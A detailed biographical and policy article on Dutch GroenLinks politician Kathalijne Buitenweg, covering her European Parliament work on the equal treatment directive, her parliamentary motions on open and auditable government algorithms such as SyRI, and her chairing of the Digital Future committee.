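# Kathalijne Buitenweg: political career and work on government algorithms

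## Education, offices and portfolios

Kathalijne Maria Buitenweg (born 27 March 1970 in Rotterdam) is a Dutch politician from GroenLinks, a green party that has since merged with the Labour Party (PvdA) to form Progressief Nederland. She was a member of the European Parliament from 1999 to 2009 and of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, from 2017 to 2021. Since 2021 she has worked for the Council of State, which advises the Dutch government and parliament on legislation.

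Buitenweg began working on algorithms while she was a member of the Tweede Kamer. She was a justice spokesperson and had long worked on equal treatment law. An algorithm here means a set of computing rules, from a simple decision tree to a model that learns from data, that a public body uses to make or support decisions about people. In 2018 she tabled motions on open algorithms in government, and in 2019 and 2020 she chaired the chamber's temporary committee on the Digital Future. Her term overlapped with the benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of childcare benefit recipients as fraudsters.

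### Studies and party work

Buitenweg studied history at the University of Amsterdam, specialising in European and American studies, and graduated in 1994. She had sat on the youth board of NIVON, a Dutch association for nature and popular education, in 1985 and 1986. In 1991 she joined the executive of the European Coordination Bureau of International Youth Organisations, where she was vice-chair from 1993 to 1995. She also belonged to the steering committee of a youth campaign against racism, xenophobia, antisemitism and intolerance run by the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation.

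After a traineeship at the European Commission in 1994–1995, she worked for GroenLinks, first as policy adviser to its delegation in the European Parliament. In 1998 she moved to The Hague to advise the party's group in the Tweede Kamer, and stayed until her election in 1999.

### The European Parliament, 1999–2009

GroenLinks placed her second on its list for the 1999 European election. EU Monitor's *Dr. K.M. (Kathalijne) Buitenweg* lists her as a member of the European Parliament from 20 July 1999 to 14 July 2009. It also describes her as an independent member, which is misleading because she entered on the GroenLinks list and sat with the Greens/European Free Alliance group.

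Buitenweg became the lead candidate of GroenLinks in 2004. The party had proposed only Joost Lagendijk, her colleague and friend, who had led the successful 1999 campaign. The party congress then passed a motion headed "we want to choose". Buitenweg put herself forward minutes before the vote, and the congress chose her over Lagendijk. She led the GroenLinks delegation until 2009.

She worked mainly on the civil liberties, justice and home affairs committee, where she sat throughout both terms. She was also a full member of the budgets committee in her first term and a substitute there from 2004 to 2007, when she became a substitute on the environment committee. Outside the committees, she worked on relations with South Africa and later with the United States. In June 2008 she announced that she would not seek a third term. She was nineteenth on the 2009 list as a *lijstduwer*, a well-known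 candidate placed low on the list to draw votes without expecting a seat. Judith Sargentini succeeded her as head of the delegation.

### The equal treatment directive

Buitenweg's best documented legislative work concerns a directive that the European Commission proposed in 2008 and that has still not become law. She was the rapporteur, the member who drafts Parliament's position on a proposal and negotiates it with the other political groups. Her committee report, *Report on the proposal for a Council directive on implementing the principle*, dated 20 March 2009, and the Commission's formal reply to Parliament, *Commission Communication on the action taken on opinions and resolutions*, both name her as rapporteur.

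In the European Parliament's plenary debate of 1 April 2009, recorded in *Equal treatment of persons irrespective of religion or belief, disability, age* (2009), Buitenweg pointed out that European law protected people unevenly. One directive from 2000 banned discrimination by race or ethnic origin both at work and in the supply of goods and services. Another covered religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only in the labour market. Buitenweg asked why a lender should be free to refuse someone a loan for being homosexual but not for being black.

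The new directive would have extended the ban on discrimination on those last four grounds to social protection (including social security and health care), education, and goods and services, including housing. Parliament wanted to go further than the Commission. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Equal treatment*, Parliament's amendments added transport and covered people who suffer discrimination on two or more grounds at once, giving them the right to raise all of those grounds in a single procedure. The amendments also covered discrimination by association, such as against someone close to a disabled person, and discrimination based on an assumption about someone's religion, disability, age or orientation.

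The amended text had wide exceptions. It left family law and the content of teaching to the member states, and it exempted advertising and the media. Measures for disabled people could not impose a disproportionate burden, and states could take ten extra years to adapt existing infrastructure. Insurers and banks could go on treating customers differently by age or disability where that was a determining factor in assessing risk. But they had to rely on actuarial principles, accurate statistics or medical knowledge, their data had to be recent and relevant, and anyone could ask to see it. They also had to show that the risk was significantly higher and that the difference in treatment was proportionate. This rule concerns when statistics on a group justify treating one of its members differently. The same problem underlies the later Dutch argument over risk profiling, the practice of selecting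 people for checks by characteristics thought to predict fraud or crime.

Manfred Weber, a German Christian Democrat who spoke for the centre-right group, said that everyone in the chamber opposed discrimination but that they disagreed about how to fight it. He asked, reasonably, why another directive was needed when ten member states had still not properly transposed the existing one. He also saw the proposal as an indirect way to harmonise family policy, feared for freedom of contract, and cited the worries of churches and newspaper publishers. Buitenweg, who had opened the debate, had already complained that an amendment from Weber and 41 others rejected the proposal outright, leaving nothing to negotiate.

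The civil liberties committee had backed her report by 34 votes to 7, with 4 abstentions, according to the March press text *Europees Parlement steunt een bredere aanpak voor gelijke behandeling*. The full Parliament followed on 2 April 2009 by 363 votes to 226. Parliament's own summary lists 12 abstentions, while AGE (2009), a European network of older people's organisations, counted 64 in a statement issued the same day. The official figure should take precedence. Left-wing and liberal members supplied the majority, and many on the centre right objected to the red tape, according to EUobserver's *EU anti-discriminatiewet krijgt groen licht*. That article's description of Parliament passing a "bill" overstates the vote's effect, because under the consultation procedure then in force, the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, had to hear Parliament's opinion but could ignore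 it.

The governments also had to agree unanimously. Commissioner Vladimír Špidla, who had brought the proposal forward, reminded members of this during the debate and asked them to stay realistic. The Lisbon Treaty, in force from 1 December 2009, made Parliament's consent necessary but kept the unanimity rule. Parltrack's *Equal treatment*, a log of the procedure, records that most governments welcomed the plan in principle at successive Council meetings, while a few held it up. In December 2012 two delegations suggested dropping it. Two years later Germany questioned the legal basis, the burden on small businesses and the intrusion on national powers, and the Dutch delegation wanted its concerns about the cost resolved.

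In February 2025 the Commission proposed withdrawing the directive. In a debate that May, a clear majority of the members who spoke opposed withdrawal, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs debate proposed withdrawal of Horizontal Anti-Discrimination Directive*. By July the Commission had changed its mind, although Euronews (2025) reported that the Council was still short of unanimity. The Commission later confirmed in a letter to ministers that it was keeping the proposal, one of 37 it had planned to withdraw, and had made it a priority file for 2026. The most recent opponents were Germany, Italy and Czechia, according to the European Disability Forum's *Good news on Equal Treatment Directive*. Buitenweg's report won a majority in Parliament but has not yet led to a change in the law.

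### University and the Institute for Human Rights

From 2010 Buitenweg worked in the European law department of the University of Amsterdam. She also belonged to the Spinelli group, a circle of about twenty politicians and academics who argued for a federal Europe with a stronger parliament and no national vetoes. In an interview about those views, Duitsland Instituut's *Aan Europa krijgt Duitsland nog een flinke kluif* (2012), she said she had enjoyed the bargaining in Brussels and regretted that compromise had become a dirty word in the Netherlands.

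Her doctoral thesis was closely related to that experience. She defended *The European Parliament's quest for representative autonomy: an internal perspective* at the law faculty on 23 September 2016, with Deirdre Curtin and W.T. Eijsbouts as supervisors and Christina Eckes as co-supervisor. The date comes from the entry *K.M. Buitenweg, 1970* in the University of Amsterdam's register of graduates. The profile of her by Atria, the Dutch institute on gender equality and women's history, wrongly places the doctorate before her next appointment; it came four years after it.

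Buitenweg joined the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights as a commissioner in 2012. The institute monitors human rights in the Netherlands and gives opinions on individual complaints of discrimination, so she was continuing her Brussels work with Dutch cases. She had a token place on the GroenLinks list in the 2006, 2010 and 2012 elections but did not win a seat.

### The Tweede Kamer, 2017–2021

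GroenLinks put Buitenweg second on its list for the general election of March 2017. She received 99,157 personal votes and took her seat on 23 March. As deputy leader of the parliamentary group, she took part in coalition talks with the liberal-conservative VVD, the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the social-liberal D66. The talks ended without GroenLinks in the government, and she spent her whole term in opposition.

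Her portfolio was justice and security. I4ADA, an organisation concerned with digital accountability, lists it as justice, security, police and the intelligence service. Atria names the same field and adds that she campaigned for a better approach to stalking, sexual crimes and marital imprisonment, in which people cannot leave a religious marriage. NL Times' topic page *Kathalijne Buitenweg* includes stories ranging from a hate crime bill in June 2020 to the government's coronavirus app that September.

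Buitenweg did not handle digital government for GroenLinks. The clearest evidence is a committee debate on the subject on 4 December 2019, where Nevin Özütok spoke for the party and Buitenweg was not among the three members present. The debate is sometimes dated to 2020 because the verbatim report, the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een algemeen overleg* (2020), was not approved until that February. Özütok asked the interior minister, Raymond Knops, which regulators supervised algorithms in practice, and put forward Amnesty International's idea of a binding human rights test before an authority buys or builds an AI system.

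Buitenweg came to government algorithms through justice rather than digital government, because Dutch ministries divided the subject between them. The interior ministry handled digital government. The Minister for Legal Protection, at the Ministry of Justice and Security, was responsible for data protection law, so parliament's standing committee for justice and security dealt with it. The same minister wrote to parliament about facial recognition in late 2019. A justice spokesperson could hardly avoid algorithms once the police and other authorities had begun to use them.

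Buitenweg does not appear to have held a digital portfolio. Neither I4ADA nor Atria lists one, and Green European Journal's *Kathalijne Buitenweg* describes her as working "particularly on justice and home affairs". There was also no standing committee on digital affairs for her to join. In May 2020, the temporary committee she chaired recommended creating one. That chair is the only formal digital office she is known to have held.

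Buitenweg made many of her proposals on algorithms through motions, which are requests to the government that members of the Tweede Kamer usually submit during a debate. The responsible minister comments on the motion and may accept it without a vote. Otherwise the chamber votes, unless the mover holds the motion over, for example to wait for a promised letter. Even a motion adopted by a large majority has no legal force, and a minister who ignores one risks only a political quarrel, so Buitenweg depended on ministers to carry out her adopted motions. Buitenweg, who had been a member of the European Parliament, told the Duitsland Instituut in 2012 that members there write amendments instead of motions and are much more involved in shaping a law.

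### The Council of State

On 24 August 2020 the newspaper *NRC* reported that Buitenweg would not stand again, and her membership of the Tweede Kamer ended after the election of March 2021. The Green European Journal and I4ADA profiles of her still list her as a sitting member of parliament.

The Council of State had already announced on 28 January 2021 that Buitenweg would join its advisory division that June as one of three new state councillors. According to a vacancy notice in the Staatscourant (2025), the official gazette, this division gives the final advice on legislation before parliament takes it up, while a separate division is the country's highest general administrative court. The advisory division also examines bills written by members of the Tweede Kamer and can advise without being asked, according to a brochure by the Raad van State (2019). It issues its advice as a body,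 so its opinions on digital legislation since 2021 can't be credited to her personally.

She was still in the division when Wynia's Week's *Opnieuw een politicus of een meer neutrale figuur* discussed who should succeed Thom de Graaf as the Council's vice-president, a post vacant from July 2026. The commentary lists her with other former politicians from GroenLinks, D66, the VVD, the CDA and the Calvinist SGP, and argues that having so many of them is a problem for the reputation of an institution that also houses a court. Atria lists her as a member of its supervisory board. She has also chaired the Clara Wichmann fund, which pays for test cases on women's rights.

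## Her case for open and testable government algorithms

Buitenweg set out her position on government algorithms in two debates with Sander Dekker, the Minister for Legal Protection. The first was a committee debate on 30 May 2018, and the second was a short plenary debate on 6 June in which members could table motions. Both dealt with a 2016 report on big data by the WRR, a scientific council that advises the Dutch government. The government had responded to the report with about ten action points a year and a half before the debates, and Buitenweg wanted to know which of them it had carried out.

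### From traceable decisions to testing

On 6 June Buitenweg began by arguing that people must be able to find out why the government made a decision about them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens*. She said "the computer says no" cannot be the answer. In her view, people make assumptions when they choose which data to collect and when they design the algorithm. These assumptions can lead to discrimination and exclusion, so she argued that it must be possible to test them.

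She gave better examples in a later committee debate, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een wetgevingsoverleg* (2020). On the choice of data, she cited the American writer Virginia Eubanks. Governments hold more data about people who struggle to manage on their own, because they have more contact with them. A system that searches those data will find more to investigate among the poor, even if the rich cheat just as often. On the algorithm itself, she described a program that could tell wolves from arctic foxes. It turned out to rely on the snow in the background of the fox pictures, so it would have failed on a fox photographed on grass. Nobody could have known this from its answers alone, which were correct.

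On 30 May, according to the Tweede Kamer's record, Buitenweg accepted that the government could not always publish its algorithms where security was at stake, but said that those algorithms then had to be testable in some other way. She pointed to New York, where the mayor had set up a task force to examine the city's algorithms, including for discrimination by age, race, religion or citizenship. She also asked how much a human had to contribute before a decision no longer counted as automated. Using the screening of airline passenger data as an example, she asked whether a human check was needed if the same traveller was picked out at the airport every time.

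Jan Middendorp of the VVD called foreign algorithms that discriminate by skin colour despicable and said the Netherlands would of course never do this. Buitenweg asked whether he was certain that skin colour played no part in Dutch algorithms or in the selection of their data. He replied that he hoped so. She then asked whether his party would support having all algorithms, especially in security, tested by "a kind of committee" if they could not be tested in public. Middendorp said this more or less repeated a motion he had just heard.

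When Kees Verhoeven of D66 pressed him further, Middendorp agreed that the government should stop any discrimination that came to light, but thought it more important to write algorithms that did not discriminate. This doesn't really answer Buitenweg. A programmer who doesn't want to discriminate can still work from skewed data, and without a test neither the programmer nor the minister will notice.

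### Motions 117 and 119

Middendorp meant motion no. 117, which Verhoeven drafted and Buitenweg and Michiel van Nispen of the Socialist Party (SP) co-signed. Verhoeven, Buitenweg and Van Nispen (2018) asked the government to aim to publish the workings and source code of algorithms with a significant impact on citizens, along with information about the data files used. Where weighty reasons prevented publication, they wanted a technical audit for unintended discrimination and other harmful effects, and they wanted the government to publish the result.

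Dekker asked Verhoeven to postpone the motion. In return he promised a letter in the third quarter of 2018 on what publication would mean in practice. Verhoeven checked with his co-signatories, who nodded, and the chamber postponed the motion.

Buitenweg was the only signatory of motion no. 119, which concerned the courts. She argued that many data projects affect society as a whole, while the right to complain still depended largely on individual harm. The WRR had advised giving civil society organisations a stronger position in legal proceedings, and on 30 May Buitenweg had complained that the government instead promised more "dialogue". In the motion, she requested an investigation into wider collective court action. Dekker accepted it immediately, though the radical-right PVV had its opposition recorded. It was the least demanding of the three motions, since the government only had to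 investigate and report back.

### Disclosure against gaming

Dekker said that he supported openness and that the government should set a good example, but he raised practical objections. The tax authority uses formulas and decision trees to pick out deviations from a mass of tax returns. If it published them, dishonest taxpayers could adjust their returns to stay below the threshold. Disclosure would also take a great deal of work, because the government uses so many algorithms, both simple and complex. He offered to look into a quality test that could detect a strong unwanted bias in algorithms that had to stay secret.

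Middendorp also raised a security concern. He said his party had championed open data for years, but the government should not hand tools to people who mean harm. He gave the example of someone able to hack every traffic light in the country. Chris van Dam of the CDA also wanted national security to be considered, and Dekker agreed to cover it in his letter.

The objection about gaming is strong. A fraud check works partly because people do not know what triggers it, and honest taxpayers pay for the fraud it misses. But the objection applies to some indicators much more than others. A taxpayer who learns that the authority checks deductions above a certain amount can claim slightly less, while one who learns that it selects by age, nationality or neighbourhood can do little with the information. Those indicators are also the most likely to discriminate, so the government could often disclose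 them without weakening enforcement much.

The objection about workload is weaker, at least against the motion as written. Dekker spoke of publishing all algorithms of all types, but the signatories had only asked the government to aim to publish those with a significant impact on citizens.

An audit largely satisfies both sides. The auditor can see the thresholds without the public seeing them, and can report whether the system treats one group worse than another. Dekker's quality test was similar, but he did not promise to publish the results. An audit costs money too, and the motion did not say who would carry it out or how independent that person had to be. It also does little for someone who wants to contest a particular decision, because showing that a system is fair on average does not tell a person wrongly selected for a check what information led to their selection.

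Verhoeven, rather than Buitenweg, did much of the later parliamentary work on supervision. In June 2019 the chamber adopted a motion by Verhoeven and Harry van der Molen (CDA) on supervision of government algorithms. GroenLinks voted in favour and the VVD against (Tweede Kamer, *Stemming motie Digitale Overheid*, 2019). That September, Verhoeven and Van der Molen noted that the government had no good view of all the algorithms that public bodies were developing and using (*Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Van der Molen*, 2019). In October 2020, the D66 members Van Beukering-Huijbregts and Verhoeven submitted parliamentary questions asking how many predictive policing projects the police were running and how they kept existing prejudices out of them (*Vragen van de leden Van Beukering-Huijbregts en Verhoeven*, 2020).

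### SyRI

Verhoeven and Buitenweg also applied their demand to SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system that linked government databases to flag people for possible fraud. In motion no. 118, *Motie van de leden Verhoeven en Buitenweg* (2018), they pointed out that SyRI's logic was secret although the system could significantly affect citizens. They asked the government to publish SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis, to have the system audited, and to publish the audit's result.

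SyRI belonged to the Ministry of Social Affairs, so Dekker left the reply to its state secretary, Tamara van Ark. Two days later she explained the system in a letter, the Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2018). It worked as follows:

1. The bodies involved, which included the tax authority, municipalities, two benefit agencies and the labour inspectorate, supplied data that they already held.
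2. The system compared these files with each other and tested them against a risk model, looking for discrepancies.
3. If it found one, at least one of the bodies had to investigate, with safeguards such as hearing the person concerned.
4. Only then could an authority take a decision with legal consequences.

Van Ark stressed that SyRI took no automatic decisions and was not a tool for predicting whether an individual might break the rules. Buitenweg had described it as a way to pick out potential fraudsters. These accounts are closer than they sound, because although the data may have been factual, someone still had to decide which discrepancies were suspicious, and that judgement was part of the secret risk model.

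Buitenweg later used water consumption to show how much room for interpretation such a judgement leaves. High use may suggest that more people live at an address than they admit, and low use that nobody lives there. In May 2018 she also warned that the purpose of these systems kept changing. She said the municipality of Capelle aan den IJssel was now using the database and its algorithms to promote "spontaneous" compliance with rules and to combat neighbourhood decline.

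Van Ark advised against the motion for two reasons. Opponents of SyRI had taken the state to court in March 2018, and she did not want to release information outside those proceedings while they lasted. The ministry had also refused a freedom of information request for the risk model, because offenders could adapt their behaviour to it. The second reason does not apply to a confidential audit. Van Ark rejected an audit only because of the court case, so nobody would check SyRI for discrimination while its opponents were challenging it in court.

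Verhoeven had been reluctant to postpone the vote on this motion because the matter had dragged on for so long and he wanted the chamber to take a position. But he postponed it on 12 June 2018, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemmingen moties Big data en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens* (2018), so neither of the two motions on publishing algorithms came to a vote that month.

In February 2020 the court in The Hague went further than the motion, holding that SyRI violated the right to private and family life and striking down the legislation (OpenGlobalRights, *Hollow rights victories?*). The judges saw a risk that the system would inadvertently make links based on bias, for instance about lower socio-economic status or an immigration background. The authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households.

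Secrecy was central to the ruling. Van Nispen later summarised it for the committee, saying that the government could analyse large amounts of data on people under no suspicion, using secret risk models, without telling them. According to Ferd Grapperhaus, the Minister of Justice and Security, the court had said that it could not see what the state was doing. The state lost largely because nobody could check the model, which it had withheld to protect both its enforcement and its position in court.

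The case also supports Buitenweg's argument for collective action. People who do not know that a system has analysed their data have no reason to go to court, and civil rights organisations brought this challenge. But they did so under the existing rules, so the law already allowed some collective action.

### The law on data processing by partnerships

The ruling did not ban the government from linking data. Grapperhaus read it as requiring clear rules, specific purposes and transparency, and believed a bill already before parliament met those requirements. Critics called the bill "Super-SyRI". It gave a legal basis to four existing partnerships in which public bodies, and sometimes private companies, share data on organised crime, fraud, unexplained wealth and people with complex problems. It also allowed the government to add partnerships by order in council, without a new act of parliament.

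Buitenweg opened the committee debate on 7 December 2020. She supported the aim and agreed that sharing data should become easier, but she worried about the accumulation of small steps. She quoted the WRR on function creep, the gradual use of a system for more and more purposes: each new link between databases has its own justification, but parliament never debates the end result. She noted "to our shame" that the chamber had passed the SyRI legislation without any debate.

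Her main objection was that an order in council would be enough to start automated data analysis, in which algorithms search the pooled data for patterns or test people against profiles. The partnerships would have to give the public an accessible explanation of the patterns and indicators they used. Buitenweg did not think this was sufficient, because a minister can give a clear and well-meant explanation of a system that works differently. She wanted someone to be able to look "under the bonnet". She also argued that the bill's requirement of a careful human check ruled out self-learning algorithms whose steps nobody could follow from start to finish.

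She and Grapperhaus also disagreed about purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation may use personal data only for the purpose for which it collected them. Buitenweg gave the example of a school, which collects information to educate children. If an order in council brought schools into a partnership, that information could be used to fight crime. Grapperhaus answered that participants could refuse to supply data for weighty reasons, and that the partnership could pass on results only for compatible public tasks. He added, correctly, that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) permits use for an incompatible purpose if a law explicitly provides for it. But he thereby conceded much of her point, because the bill was the law that would permit the change of purpose.

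Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius of the VVD made the best case for the bill. She had worked on an Amsterdam scheme in which about forty organisations shared information about the city's most persistent young offenders, and said that reoffending had fallen by 60% in the scheme's early years. She described youth workers who did not know that a criminal older brother had moved back home and was using his siblings for his crimes. She said that professionals kept asking for a clear legal basis and that GroenLinks was responding with distrust and comparisons with China.

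Buitenweg took offence at this. She had mentioned China only in response to a VVD proposal to let the partnerships share data with each other. She also distinguished the Amsterdam scheme, which concerned young people the authorities already knew, from profiling, which ranks everyone by their potential to commit an offence. Yeşilgöz-Zegerius did not really address this distinction. Evidence that the Amsterdam scheme works is of little use in judging whether profiling is proportionate.

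Buitenweg repeatedly asked Grapperhaus who would check the algorithms and whether people would be told that a system had analysed their data. He first listed general safeguards, including privacy audits, annual reports and committees to advise on legality. Near the end he said more specifically that the Dutch data protection authority and the organisations' own data protection officers had to be able to test the algorithms, and that the GDPR required the partnerships to inform people actively. But that duty has exceptions, including when informing people would seriously harm the purpose of the processing, which is easy to argue in a fraud investigation. Buitenweg also doubted that the data protection authority, whose own chairman had called its backlog laughable, could cope with the extra work.

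She had tabled two amendments of her own:

- No. 8 would have made the law expire after five years unless parliament renewed it. She had raised the idea of such sunset clauses in May 2018, because the effectiveness of a big data system is often hard to judge in advance. Grapperhaus advised against the amendment. The partnerships would outlive the law, he argued, and would then operate without its safeguards. He preferred an evaluation after five years, although an evaluation does not force parliament to decide again.
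- No. 13 would have barred the partnerships from using algorithms whose results people could not trace and check. Grapperhaus left this one to the chamber's judgement, which is how a minister signals that he has no objection.

The second amendment turned her argument of June 2018 into a proposed legal rule, and this time the minister did not oppose it. He did advise against an amendment by Van Nispen and Buitenweg that would have removed the exceptions to the duty to explain the analysis. Their motion with Verhoeven also failed to persuade him to ask the Council of State and the data protection authority for new advice before the vote. The government was willing to accept that algorithms must be checkable, but wanted to keep the option of not explaining them to the public.

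The bill was still pending in 2021, when OpenGlobalRights reported that rights groups considered it even more far-reaching than SyRI. The upper house passed it in June 2024, and the law took effect in March 2025.

### Private companies

Buitenweg wanted to extend the same approach to business. In a motion of 4 June 2020, *Motie van het lid Buitenweg* (Buitenweg, 2020), she observed that companies increasingly used AI to make decisions and target potential customers, which could lead to unequal treatment or manipulation. The government had already drawn up guidelines for its own algorithms and was working on an impact assessment, a set of questions for organisations about an algorithm's risks. She asked the government to map the risks of far-reaching AI in the private sector, examine how far companies could use the same guidelines and assessments, and see how policy could encourage their use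 until European legislation arrived.

This was a modest request for someone who had spent years on equal treatment law, since it would not have required companies to publish or audit anything. The government already expected the European Commission to propose rules in early 2021, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2020). In the same document, the government said it was looking for ways to strengthen the position of digital consumers, in line with an earlier motion by Buitenweg and the Labour member William Moorlag that the chamber had adopted.

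## The Digital Future committee and parliament's own knowledge

Buitenweg's motions concerned the government's use of algorithms. As chair of the Digital Future committee, she examined whether members of the Tweede Kamer knew enough about digital technology to supervise the ministers who used it.

### Origins and membership

On 4 June 2019 the chamber adopted a motion by Verhoeven calling for parliament to investigate how it could build up knowledge of digitalisation and gain more political control over it. Verhoeven, Buitenweg, Middendorp and Van Dam, who had all taken part in the 2018 debates with Dekker, then wrote a research proposal. The chamber approved it on 2 July and set up a temporary committee of seven members from seven parties:

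- Kathalijne Buitenweg (GroenLinks), chair
- Kees Verhoeven (D66), vice-chair
- Jan Middendorp (VVD)
- Chris van Dam (CDA)
- Danai van Weerdenburg (PVV)
- Gerrit Jan van Otterloo (50PLUS, a pensioners' party)
- Farid Azarkan (DENK, which focuses on the interests of Dutch people with a migration background)

The committee had to find out how the chamber could strengthen its knowledge of digitalisation and better manage its wanted and unwanted effects. This task concerned parliament's own organisation, and Buitenweg later said it had disappointed some people outside parliament who had hoped for a digital policy agenda.

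The members commissioned three studies. Radboud University examined parliamentary debates on digital subjects from 2009 to 2019, and a research group at Utrecht University did three case studies. The Rathenau Instituut, a Dutch institute that studies technology and society, used published material to survey ten countries, then studied five of them more closely through interviews and visits. The committee also held round tables with regulators, academics, companies and local authorities, and received the European commissioner Margrethe Vestager in The Hague. Three members of the government coordinated digital policy. The committee spoke to one of them, Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, but the pandemic prevented its planned talks with the other two, Knops and Grapperhaus.

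### The diagnosis

Buitenweg presented the Tweede Kamer's report *Update vereist* ("Update required") on 28 May 2020. The committee's main finding was that the chamber dealt with digitalisation in fragments. Each standing committee followed one ministry and handled the digital side of its field as an extra, without specialist staff. Most members had little time for the subject, and often only a handful worked on it seriously at any given moment.

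The committee's best example was a set of three letters about AI that the government sent on 8 October 2019:

1. Keijzer sent an action plan for AI to the economic affairs committee.
2. Kajsa Ollongren, the interior minister at the time, wrote about AI, public values and human rights to the interior committee.
3. Dekker wrote to the justice committee about safeguards against the risks of data analysis by the government.

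The ministers had coordinated the letters, but in parliament three committees put them on separate agendas and mostly different spokespersons discussed them, so that coordination was lost.

The case studies suggested that the choice of committee also shaped the debate. Economic affairs spokespersons dominated the discussion of 5G, while health spokespersons were much less involved. When parliament debated cameras that read number plates, the parties argued about how long the police could keep the data, but did not discuss how widely the police should use the technology or whether it was desirable.

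The Radboud researchers found that members mostly used their powers to draw attention to digital subjects and rarely to regulate them. Members asked ministers for targets, action plans, studies and overviews. The committee listed eight recent policy papers by members as an important exception. Verhoeven wrote or co-wrote four of them, and Buitenweg none.

The evidence for fragmentation is good, but the evidence for a lack of knowledge is weaker. The Radboud researchers counted how often members used digital terms in plenary debates, which measures how much they talked about the subject but not how well they understood it. The committee described a gradual rise, but the figures Martin Bosma of the PVV later read out to the chamber were more uneven, with just under 150 uses in 1998, 400 in 2000, a steep fall and another peak in 2015. The committees' knowledge agendas, which list the subjects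 on which they plan to commission or carry out research, provided better evidence. Until 2020, only the interior, economic affairs and justice committees had explicitly included digitalisation in theirs.

### What the committee wrote about AI

The committee warned that people cannot always trace how an AI system reached a decision, and that assumptions in its data can distort the results. It gave the example of a recruitment system at Amazon that put applications from women at the bottom of the pile. The system had learned to use sex as a criterion from past data on the IT industry, where more men work.

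Its example from policing was software that, when tested on police data from Oakland, California, predicted drug crime mainly in places where officers had already recorded a lot of it. If the police then send more officers to those places, they will find more crime there and miss it elsewhere, so the prediction appears to come true. The committee wanted clear rules on transparency and built-in prejudice, and rules to prevent computers from making the final decision.

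This is close to what Buitenweg had argued in 2018, but the report was a cross-party text. She signed the foreword on behalf of all seven members, including Middendorp, who had argued with her about testing algorithms, and Van Weerdenburg of the PVV. The committee asked for less than she had, and none of its recommendations would have made the government publish or audit an algorithm. On supervision, it suggested only that regulators might need to work together more closely or that a new regulator might be necessary. Buitenweg told the chamber that she had political opinions about many of these matters but, as chair, had to keep to what the members had agreed.

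### Other parliaments and the five recommendations

The Rathenau researchers found several ways for a parliament to organise its knowledge. British committees carry out their own inquiries, and the British, German and American parliaments have research offices for science and technology. In Norway, six members from five parties run a technology group that holds five informal meetings a year for their colleagues.

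Germany was the most relevant example, because the Bundestag had set up a standing committee on the digital agenda in 2013. The committee had struggled to fulfil its role. It dealt with four of the fourteen ministries, while committees that followed a single ministry had more status and more often took the lead on legislation. But its members learned a lot, and they used this knowledge to brief colleagues in their own parties or replace them in debates.

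Buitenweg's committee still chose a standing committee, but tried to avoid the German weakness. It proposed that the new committee should deal primarily with one minister, like any other, while remaining free to summon the rest. If the government divided the subject among several ministers, the chamber would choose which one. The five recommendations were:

1. Set up a standing committee on Digital Affairs after the next election, to examine legislation, explore developments that cut across committees, and give the government and outside organisations a point of contact.
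2. Draw up a yearly knowledge agenda on digitalisation, with a research budget.
3. Let the new committee's staff support the other committees.
4. Check whether the law and its supervision have gaps, partly by hearing the various regulators together.
5. Follow EU legislation from an early stage, so that the chamber can influence the Dutch position.

The comparison gave only limited support for the first recommendation. In its written answers, the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2020), the committee acknowledged that the Rathenau researchers had not explicitly measured how satisfied parliaments were with their methods. The only standing committee on digitalisation that the researchers studied closely, the German one, did not work very well.

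### The plenary debate

The chamber debated the report on 30 September 2020, and the committee's members sat in the seats normally reserved for ministers to answer questions. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering*, most speakers supported the recommendations, but Harry van der Molen of the CDA feared that members outside the new committee would behave as if they had outsourced the subject to it. Bart van Gent of the VVD worried about competition between committees.

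Buitenweg answered with the example of CoronaMelder, the government's coronavirus app. The health committee had handled the legislation, and its members suddenly faced questions about Bluetooth and about whether Apple and Google were building surveillance infrastructure. Spokespersons from other committees had to be brought in. A digital committee could have studied such questions beforehand, while the health committee would still have decided how the app fitted into testing policy. She also expected more members to take an interest once they saw digitalisation as a political choice rather than a natural phenomenon.

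This is a plausible answer to Van der Molen, but it depends on the other committees using the new committee's knowledge. The Rathenau researchers had found that members of temporary inquiries abroad did not always manage to pass on what they had learned.

Bosma was the only speaker who opposed the plan. He mocked the inquiry as a year of suspense about a foregone conclusion, since most of its members had already lobbied for a permanent committee. His criticism had some basis, as the IT trade publication Computable reported that members had already raised the idea when they discussed Verhoeven's motion in 2019. In the research proposal that followed, the Tweede Kamer working group cited parliaments such as Finland's that had separate committees for technology. Buitenweg replied that the members had known they wanted to pool knowledge, but had spent a long time discussing how to fit this into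 the chamber's structure.

Bosma also made a more practical objection. Almost everything a ministry does now involves IT, so the defence, social affairs and health committees would all insist on keeping their own subjects, and nobody would settle the disputes. He also thought that the interior committee already did much of the proposed work. Verhoeven admitted that there was no clear dividing line and that members would have to settle disputes among themselves, but he pointed out that they already argued about which committee should discuss the EU budget or the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Bosma was right that the committee had not worked out the division of labour, but the three AI letters show that the existing division did not work well either.

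Several speakers asked whether the Netherlands needed a minister for digital affairs. Verhoeven said the committee considered this logical but that it was for the next government to decide. In its written answers, the Tweede Kamer committee had also addressed why digitalisation should have its own committee when discrimination and privacy, which also affect every field, had none. It compared digitalisation with finance and European policy, specialist subjects that matter to every committee but also have their own committees.

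*Motie van het lid Van der Molen c.s* (Van der Molen, 2020) proposed that the chamber adopt all the recommendations and set up the standing committee after the next election. Members from GroenLinks, the VVD, D66 and 50PLUS co-signed it. The chamber adopted the motion on 6 October, with only the PVV against, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering* (2020). The PVV's own member Van Weerdenburg had helped to write the plan. Unlike Buitenweg's motions on algorithms, this one did not depend on a minister, because the chamber decides on its own organisation.

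### The standing committee since 2021

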